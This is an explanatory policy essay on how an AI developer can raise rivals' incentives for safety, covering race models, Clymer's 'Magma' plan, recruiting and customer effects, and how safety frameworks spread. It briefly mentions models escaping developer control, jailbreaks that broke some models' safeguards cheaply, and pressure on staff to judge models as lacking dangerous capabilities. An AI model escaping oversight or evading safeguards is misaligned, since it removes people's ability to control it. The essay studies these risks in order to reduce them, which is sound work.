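# How an AI developer can raise its rivals' motivation to make AI safe

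## Why one developer's caution is not enough

A small number of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models in the world. A company that trains models at or near this highest level of capability is a frontier developer. (Lawmakers in California needed a sharper line for SB 53, their AI safety law of 2025. As the National Law Review explains, the law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on such developers with yearly revenues above $500 million.)

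Several of these companies expect that AI models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that the models could escape human control. A mitigation is a measure that makes such harm less likely or less severe, such as testing a model, protecting it from theft, or delaying its release. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks it compared set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection.

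A company that follows its own safety framework is still exposed to the risks from other companies' models. If a rival's model helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, the epidemic reaches the careful company's staff and customers along with everyone else. But the rival alone would have had to pay to prevent it, through engineers' salaries, computing time and sales lost during further testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have the least reason to invest in safety where the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and many of the possible harms fall on third parties.

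Competition adds a second problem, because safety work takes time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how a race to the bottom starts. One company spends less on safety and moves faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', so they have a reason to cut their own safety spending to regain their places. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worth it, even with all the advantages of being first.

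*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a stylised race against an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants were playing a game rather than running a company, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is among real developers. But it suggests that the rivals that most need a mitigation may be the hardest to persuade if they are also behind.

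Anthropic now accounts for this problem in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023 and rewritten as version 3 in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The July 2026 text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" and separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

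The argument that one developer's caution is not enough is convenient for a company that wants to keep going. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the new version abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he treats the change as a question of trust. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic that September, is harsher about Anthropic and OpenAI in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "Neither company is acting responsibly." In the same article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls it absurd to race forward at all costs, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rules out a pause because China would not join it. People who disagree about whom to blame mostly agree that a single company cannot slow the field down.

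### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly quantifies this by modeling three developers that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all three. In the starting scenario, each spends 50% of its computing power on this research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time.

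If a common rule held all three developers to the research share that is best for them jointly, research would drop to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. The 18 months would become 69, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%. If only one developer adopted that share, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the one the common rule would achieve.

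Even this gain comes mostly from the careful company's own model no longer adding danger. By Gan's formula for the combined hazard, the probability would drop to about 61% if the two rivals carried on exactly as before, so their reaction accounts for only about four percentage points. When the prize is small compared with what each developer already stands to lose, a little restraint by one of them instead makes the others speed up.

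The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses them to illustrate a mechanism, not to estimate the real risk. Even with considerable doubt about these figures, a careful developer can conclude that its example has some effect on its rivals, but that it also needs other ways to influence them.

### Clymer's plan for "Magma"

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025), by Josh Clymer of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists ways a developer can raise its rivals' motivation to make AI safe. It is a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, whose only aim is to reduce the risk that AI systems, or people who control them, disempower democratic governments. Clymer presents it as a rough playbook and an informal summary of a worldview. One reader said Magma sounds most like Anthropic.

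The plan rests on assumptions that not everyone shares:

- Magma is within a few months of the frontier as of early 2025.
- AI will be able to automate AI research within three years at the latest.
- Once that happens, improvements in software alone could plausibly produce vastly superhuman AI within about a year.
- Nobody knows how hard it is to make such systems safe, which makes an immediate attempt to shut everything down less attractive than it would be if safety were known to be very hard.

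Magma tries to make its own AI safe, to gain access to more powerful AI that can help, and to reduce the danger from other developers' systems. Clymer separates two tasks within the last goal. The first is to make safety easier for others, for example by sharing safety research or giving resources to outside researchers. The second is to increase other developers' motivation to make AI safe, for which he lists five strategies. Magma can set norms by making its own decisions responsibly. It can demonstrate risks, for instance by publishing a "smoking gun" example of a model that works against its developers' intentions. It can advocate helpful regulation. It can coordinate with other developers, perhaps by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a slowdown. And it can adopt and improve methods for verifying that everyone keeps to an agreement.

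A free monitoring tool changes nothing at a company that doesn't want to monitor its models, or that thinks monitoring would delay its work by a month.

The most disputed part of the plan is about speed. Clymer advises Magma to scale up its AI's capabilities about as fast as it can until AI makes software research at least three times faster, and to accept no safety work that would slow it down by more than about 5% before then. He admits that this sounds reckless. His case is that a leading position brings better AI labour for safety research, more convincing demonstrations of risk, money, computing power and influence over governments. The costs are low early on, he thinks, because the systems are not yet capable of extreme harm and because slowing down would not lead anyone else to slow down. Both conditions weaken as capabilities grow, and at some point after the threefold speed-up he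 expects a significant slowdown to become the better choice. (If a coordinated pause is out of reach and Magma is falling behind, his last resort is "self-destruction", letting itself be overtaken.)

Clymer himself lists the main objection, that a faster Magma puts more competitive pressure on everyone else. The advice therefore works against the motivation that his five strategies are meant to raise, since every advance by Magma makes its rivals think they would lose more from a month of delay. Gan's model partly supports Clymer. In its baseline, a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others, though a drastic one slows them somewhat. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) disputes the more basic claim that going fast is clearly good even for a purely selfish developer.

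It is also unclear whether the early period has ended. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and Pachocki wrote, according to Axios, that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Neither statement includes a speed-up figure to compare with Clymer's threefold mark. But a developer that still cites his advice as a reason to go fast must now show that it has not yet reached that mark.

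### When a rival adopts a mitigation

A simple inequality helps to keep the different ways of motivating a rival apart. A company that looks only to its own interests adopts a mitigation when

(Δp × L) + R + P > C + D

Here Δp is how much the company thinks the mitigation lowers the probability of an accident, and L is the loss that the company itself would bear if the accident happened. R is what the mitigation brings in reputation, staff and customers, and P is the legal penalty it avoids. The company weighs these benefits against C, the direct cost, and D, the value of the time lost to competitors.

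Suppose a mitigation cuts the risk of a serious accident by one percentage point. It costs the company $50 million and delays a release by one month, which costs another $100 million. The accident would cost society $100 billion but the company only $5 billion. No law covers the mitigation and no customer cares about it, so R and P are zero.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $100 billion | $5 billion |
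| Value of cutting the risk by one percentage point | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Direct cost plus delay | at most $150 million | $150 million |
| Result | worth doing | $100 million short |

The company declines a measure worth $1 billion to society even though it judges the risk correctly. The $150 million may overstate the cost to society, because some of the business the company loses that month goes to a competitor.

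In this example, neither better evidence nor a delay shared by every competitor is enough by itself. Better evidence cannot close the gap, since the company already has the right figure and would act only if it believed that the mitigation cut the risk by more than three percentage points. If every competitor waited the same month and D fell to zero, the company would only break even, with a cost and a benefit of $50 million each. It would still need another incentive, such as a modest fine or a customer who insists on the mitigation. If a company instead underestimates the danger and believes that the mitigation cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it values the measure at $5 million, and any remedy must then include better evidence.

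Real companies differ from the invented one, mostly in ways that widen the gap. One difference is that L has a ceiling. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and even a very large company can be judgment-proof after a catastrophe. A company that would go bankrupt at $5 billion of damages has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $10 billion or $100 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental liability, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against damages it will never pay.

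The terms also affect one another. Making a company liable for accidents does more than increase L. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), liability for the company that supplies the AI model directly raises safety spending. But it also reduces the profits of the supplier and of the firms that build products on its model, leaving them all with less to spend on safety. The supplier may be able to pass its liability on through higher access fees. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of safety costs involved.

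D is the term on which Gan's model has most to offer. A racing developer in that model accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule the developers would accept the delay for 0.25%, because the prize goes to one of them whatever the pace. Of the 8.3%, the competition for the prize makes up 7.5%.

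The prize for speed and each developer's neglect of some of the hazard it adds for the group multiply each other's effects, so the prize is only part of the problem. Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if speed no longer won any prize, and to 33% if the prize stayed but each developer had to count all of the hazard that its own research adds for the group. But in a milder scenario that starts from a 25% chance, making developers count the full hazard slows them more than removing the prize does. Even the common rule in this model counts only the developers' own stakes and leaves out the other $95 billion in the invented example, which falls on outsiders.

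A careful developer can reach each of these terms, by different routes:

- Competition for staff and customers raises R, if enough of them prefer a safer company.
- A published safety framework lowers C, because a rival can copy a policy more cheaply than it can invent one.
- Published evidence of danger corrects Δp at a company that has underestimated the risk.
- A costly choice, such as giving up revenue, also works on Δp, by making the warning that goes with it easier to believe.
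- An agreement among developers, with a way of verifying it, shrinks D, since a company that waits together with its rivals loses little ground to them.
- A law that binds every developer creates P, and it reduces D as well if it imposes the same delay on all of them.
- A warning that officials and the public take seriously works on P at one remove, by making such a law more likely.

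## Competition for staff and customers

The company in the invented example would have adopted the mitigation if doing so had earned it just over $100 million worth of reputation, staff and customers. Anthropic hopes to create such rewards across the industry. It calls this idea a race to the top, in which staff, customers and the public reward a company for adopting safe practices, and other companies then copy it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the aim is "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

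For this to work, four things have to happen in turn:

1. A company adopts a practice that makes its AI safer.
2. Some recruits or customers choose the company for that reason.
3. Rivals find out why they lost those people.
4. Rivals adopt the practice too.

Why people choose a company matters as much as which one they choose. If researchers join a careful company because it pays well, its rivals learn to pay more rather than to be more careful.

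### Telling rivals why they lost a recruit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks every candidate who accepts to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". He says a similar dynamic "sometimes" occurs with customers and the media.

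He has told this story for at least two years. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying at a 2024 conference that after five such messages the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. In a podcast interview that November (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), his example of X was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic had worked on it for three or four years with no commercial use, and he said that it often drew recruits. Interpretability teams then appeared at other companies. Amodei thought that Anthropic's work had inspired some of these companies and that others were afraid of looking less responsible.

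This account is one executive's recollection of his own policy. He names no rival or recruit, and he doesn't say how many practices spread and how many didn't. Other companies may have had their own reasons to start interpretability teams. Testimony from a manager at one of them who remembered the recruits' messages would be much stronger evidence.

Interpretability is also easy to copy. A rival can hire a small team for it without delaying any product, so C is low and D is zero. Even if Amodei is right about why it spread, that is little evidence that rivals would copy an extra month of testing. The first company's reward is also temporary. Amodei told Fridman that copying takes away Anthropic's competitive advantage, so it has to "invent some new thing".

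Zvi Mowshowitz calls the dynamic "cool" but doubts the messages. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates cite X because they have to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which gives the other company a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, because speakers give up nothing by making it, whether or not they are sincere. A recruit whose new chief executive has just asked for a particular explanation has little reason to mention money. The message is probably credible to a rival only when it comes from someone who took a worse offer.

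### Why researchers change employers

There is good evidence that researchers prefer Anthropic, but much less that safety is the reason. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, studied public LinkedIn profiles and found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, Google's AI lab, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80% stayed to the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's appeal to autonomy, flexible work, a culture that welcomes unconventional thinkers, and engineers' liking for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but does not list safety as a reason.

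More recent figures come from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Five current and former DeepMind employees attributed the departures to cash-heavy offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Others were unhappy that a research lab had turned to making products. Safety isn't among the reported reasons, though five interviews are a small sample.

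Zeki also found that Anthropic hired 22 people in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. This ratio is a poorer measure of loyalty than it seems, because it depends heavily on growth. Suppose two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year. If one grows by 150% and the other by 27%, roughly the yearly rates Zeki gives for Anthropic and DeepMind, the first hires 16 people for each one who leaves and the second hires fewer than 4.

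The best sign that something other than salary keeps people at Anthropic comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta was making very large offers to rivals' researchers. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match the offers and said that his staff were staying anyway. But those employees also held shares, and staying turned out to be lucrative. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Money also helped Meta hire and keep engineers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left.

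Some people change jobs over safety. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. The same concern can turn people against Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If safety-minded researchers stop seeing Anthropic as the careful choice, any recruits it still attracts will give rivals no reason to copy its safety practices.

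Concern about safety is common among staff at Anthropic's rivals, which should help the strategy. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Their employers would find them hard to replace, yet they appealed to the government instead of threatening to leave because, they said, each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. On their account, staff pressure inside one company cannot outweigh D.

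### What customers reward

Consumers reacted quickly when Anthropic refused in February 2026 to loosen its safeguards for military use of Claude. The Pentagon ended Anthropic's contract and blacklisted the company on a Friday, and OpenAI announced a deal to replace it. By Saturday, Claude had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT in US app downloads, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that day, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

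Claude was already rising in the app rankings before then. KQ2 ranks it about 42nd among free iPhone apps in early February. 9to5Mac reports that it first entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign about OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Roya News' *ChatGPT Alternative Claude Soars in Downloads Amid Major Boycott* cites an estimate that US iPhone downloads of Claude were 1.1 million higher in February than in January, a rise of 240%. But Claude reached first place only on the last day of February, so this rise reflects responses to both the advertising and the refusal.

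It is also unclear whether the new users made up for the lost business. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers at the time, or one subscriber for every 18 users. If Claude's new users subscribed at the same rate and paid $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed about 15 million of them for a full year to earn $200 million. OpenAI lost some goodwill but gained the contract. A rival could reasonably conclude that refusing the Pentagon was popular but not worth copying.

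Most safety decisions get far less publicity than this, and businesses seem to buy on other grounds. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 people who choose AI platforms for their organisations. Their leading measures of success were productivity, at 55%, and lower costs, at 51%. They were answering a question about how they judge success, so they might still reject a supplier they thought unsafe. Anthropic's sales also suggest that customers buy on other grounds. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mostly to several Claude models that people disliked and an impressive one from OpenAI.

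Some safety practices annoy customers. Participants in the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reacted worst when a chatbot refused a request outright, and least badly when it complied in part. They judged a refusal in much the same way whether or not there was a good reason for it. The intent behind the request accounted for 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the answer, compared with about 22% for how the chatbot responded.

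Explaining a refusal reduces users' dissatisfaction but may not eliminate it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared chatbots that sometimes declined to answer with one that never did. When refusals were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all answers was still slightly lower than with the chatbot that never refused. A company that makes its model refuse more often, even for good reasons, therefore gives its rivals a chance to win customers with a more compliant one.

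### What customers can see

Whether customers reward a practice depends on whether they notice it and on who benefits.

| Practice | Do customers notice it? | Who benefits most? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Yes, in daily use | The customer | They pay more or stay longer |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Yes, especially when the model refuses a harmless one | Third parties | Annoyance |
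| Delaying a release for testing | Yes, as a missing product | Third parties | Some move to a rival |
| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, unless a theft becomes public | The company and third parties | Little |
| Research on keeping control of AI systems | Only what the company publishes | Everyone | Little |

Competition for customers should make AI models more reliable, because a company that fixes a fault puts immediate pressure on its rivals to fix theirs. It is a poor way to encourage the safeguards that matter most in a catastrophe. A bank can count the mistakes made by an AI model it buys, but it cannot tell whether the developer would notice a model trying to escape the developer's control. Even if the bank could tell, most of the benefit of that safeguard would go to people outside the bank.

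Staff see more of a developer's safety practices than customers do. A security engineer at a frontier developer knows roughly how hard its models would be to steal, and a researcher knows whether safety teams get the computing power they ask for. Competition for staff is therefore the better way to motivate rivals to improve practices that customers can't see, if candidates can learn about them before choosing an employer. Outside inspection could show these practices to customers too. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside examiners who have continuing, employee-like access to a developer's models and processes. A large customer could require a good report from such an evaluator before buying, although there is no sign yet that many do.

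### The price of leading

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top has a drawback. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz uses this point to argue that if a company can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first, it has less of an excuse for going as fast as it can. He argues that Anthropic currently draws its rivals into both a race towards better practices and a race towards superintelligence.

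In the inequality, Anthropic's example raises R for its rivals, while its speed raises D. Suppose copying Anthropic's example brings a rival staff and customers worth $60 million, but Anthropic's speed raises the cost of a month's delay from $100 million to $160 million. The rival is still $100 million short, as before. Nobody has measured either effect for a real company.

The sales figures support Amodei on one point. If customers leave when a company's models fall behind, a slow company will soon have few customers whose preferences its rivals could learn from. The same is probably true of ambitious researchers. The main question dividing Amodei and Mowshowitz is how far behind a company can fall before this happens, and Amodei's footnote gives no figure.

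Meanwhile, Anthropic has been speeding up. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more powerful AI. Rivals can read the prospectus too and learn from it that they have to hurry.

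Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, every rival could match Anthropic's practices and the industry would still be unsafe. Amodei does not go that far, but he no longer relies on example alone. His November essay proposes a law limiting how fast every developer may go.

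## Published safety policies and how far rivals copied them

The safety framework is the best-documented practice to have spread from one frontier developer to the others, so if the race to the top works anywhere, it should be visible here. Anthropic published the first framework, its RSP, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers who write for the AI policy organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

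In the original RSP, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and listed the protections that a model at each level would need. It called these protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if a model was about to reach the next level and the protections were not ready. It also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance.

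OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* came next, dated 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Why other companies published frameworks

Anthropic's example is only one possible reason that rivals published safety policies. METR was promoting the same idea, governments asked for such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by 2025 companies could see that laws in California and the European Union would soon require them.

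METR's influence on these policies is hard to separate from Anthropic's. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's RSP, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the basic idea, well before he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic. It may have been copying Anthropic, or both companies may have been responding to the same pitch.

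The Seoul summit explains the later frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. Companies there promised governments that they would publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs the same month, though xAI's was a draft. Anthropic's policy had been public for well over a year, so its example alone can't explain why all six published within a few weeks of one another.

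*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that kept the promise to publish a safety framework and six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never made the promise, have not published frameworks either. This comparison covers very few companies, and those that already planned to publish may have been the most willing to sign. The promise also can't explain OpenAI's framework, which came out before the summit. Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit.

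Anthropic may still have influenced the later frameworks indirectly, by giving governments an example of what to ask companies for. Under both the RSP and the Seoul promise, a company sets thresholds for severe risk and does not develop or release a model if it can't keep the risk below them. Karnofsky lists this kind of influence among the original aims of RSPs. He hoped governments would find it easier to require practices that companies had already tried voluntarily.

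Expected laws probably influenced companies' recent work on safety frameworks more than they influenced the first wave. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) links five companies' fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic had published a similar compliance document in December 2025.

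A rival's internal drafts and emails would be the best way to tell these causes apart, because they would show which document its staff worked from and who asked them to write a policy. Published documents allow two weaker checks. If rivals copied parts of Anthropic's policy that no government had asked for, Seoul and the new laws can't be the whole explanation. And if Anthropic's example kept rivals to their promises, we would expect rivals to have weakened those promises after Anthropic weakened its own.

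### What rivals copied

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, made the most detailed comparison. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. A firm promise earned a higher score than a phrase such as "we may consider".

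Anthropic came first with 34%, for the version of its RSP in force in 2025. OpenAI had 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. (SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.) Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, so Anthropic could gain 20 percentage points by copying its rivals.

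Total scores are a poor measure of imitation, since a company can earn points for things Anthropic never did. A better measure is how many other companies have the features on which Anthropic scores well.

| Feature of Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | The other 11 companies |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | 75% | Nine score at least 50% |
| A protected channel for staff to report violations | 90% | Three score at least 75%, most of the rest 10% or less |
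| An executive responsible for AI risk | 75% | Three score 25%, eight score zero |
| An oversight body besides the board of directors | 75% | One scores 10%, ten score zero |

Nearly every company adopted some procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, but very few gave a person or body the power to object to the decision. The Seoul promise included a general commitment to assign roles and responsibilities but not to appoint an officer like Anthropic's, and no other company created a close equivalent. Anthropic's example alone did little to spread this check.

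Cost, in the narrow sense of C, can't be the main reason, because a risk officer costs only a few salaries. But an officer who must approve a model before its release can also delay it, so a rival may be considering D as well. Anthropic has copied OpenAI just as little. OpenAI earned 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a standing committee that reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, while Anthropic earned 10% on the same measure.

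The study also suggests where more copying would help. In governance, which includes audits and who may decide what, the best practices combined would score 75%, against a median of 20%. It suggests that companies could adopt methods that banks and airlines have long used. In risk analysis, where a company must state how much danger it will accept and how it will measure that danger, even the best practices combined would score only 39%. The methods may not exist yet, in which case rivals have little to copy.

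### From promises to practice

SaferAI scored the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well by promising a lot even if it did little. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring what companies did. They divided eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole group then settled the rest.

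The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple scored 13%. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. They scored much lower on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may protect their weights well without disclosing how, since publishing the details could help an attacker.

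These scores don't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and her colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. Measuring the commitments' effect would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed.

The July 2026 ratings put the companies in a similar order. Seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The four companies without a framework received a D- or F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share strong concerns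 about advanced AI. Mistral, which received an F, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

A framework also doesn't guarantee that a company's safeguards work. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models, all from companies with frameworks, help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held.

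At least one rival's framework has led it to disclose something important. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as its Preparedness Framework defines them, in an unreleased model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI might have warned the public anyway, but a threshold fixed in advance made the result harder to treat as routine. On this point OpenAI's framework goes further than Anthropic's earlier RSP, which has never had a formal threshold for cyberattacks.

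### What Anthropic changed in version 3

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of the policy that the others had followed. Williams and Freund set out the changes in detail, and the main ones are these:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Anthropic pauses | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own future standard | A recommendation to the whole industry |
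| Protections already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Plans for more capable models | Higher ASLs, never clearly defined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Public account of the risk | Reports tied to particular models or safeguards | A Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months |
| A rival has better mitigations | No commitment | A significant effort to match them, if the cost is similar |

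Anthropic also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for staff and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It did not lower any existing protection.

The Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in them Anthropic must explain why it decided to go ahead. If part of the reason is that Anthropic adds little to a danger that rivals already create, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the report. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and outside review of their contents is required only in rare cases.

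Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He sees a safety framework mainly as a "forcing function", a public goal that makes a company work harder on mitigations because missing it would be embarrassing. The goal has to be ambitious but achievable. He believes the old RSP did this well for ASL-3, which required Anthropic's models to resist "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Strong resistance needed work from many teams with other priorities, and the RSP gave them a common goal. He doubts Anthropic would have managed it otherwise.

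According to Karnofsky, the levels above ASL-3 did not create the sense of urgency that had helped with ASL-3. People generally understood these levels to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that models took longer to reach those levels.

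His other main argument is that the old policy made it harder for Anthropic to judge its models honestly. Anthropic would have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds and the protections were missing. Karnofsky writes of "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decision as a result, but he felt the pressure himself. He also believes that a pause by one company would mostly look like a false alarm.

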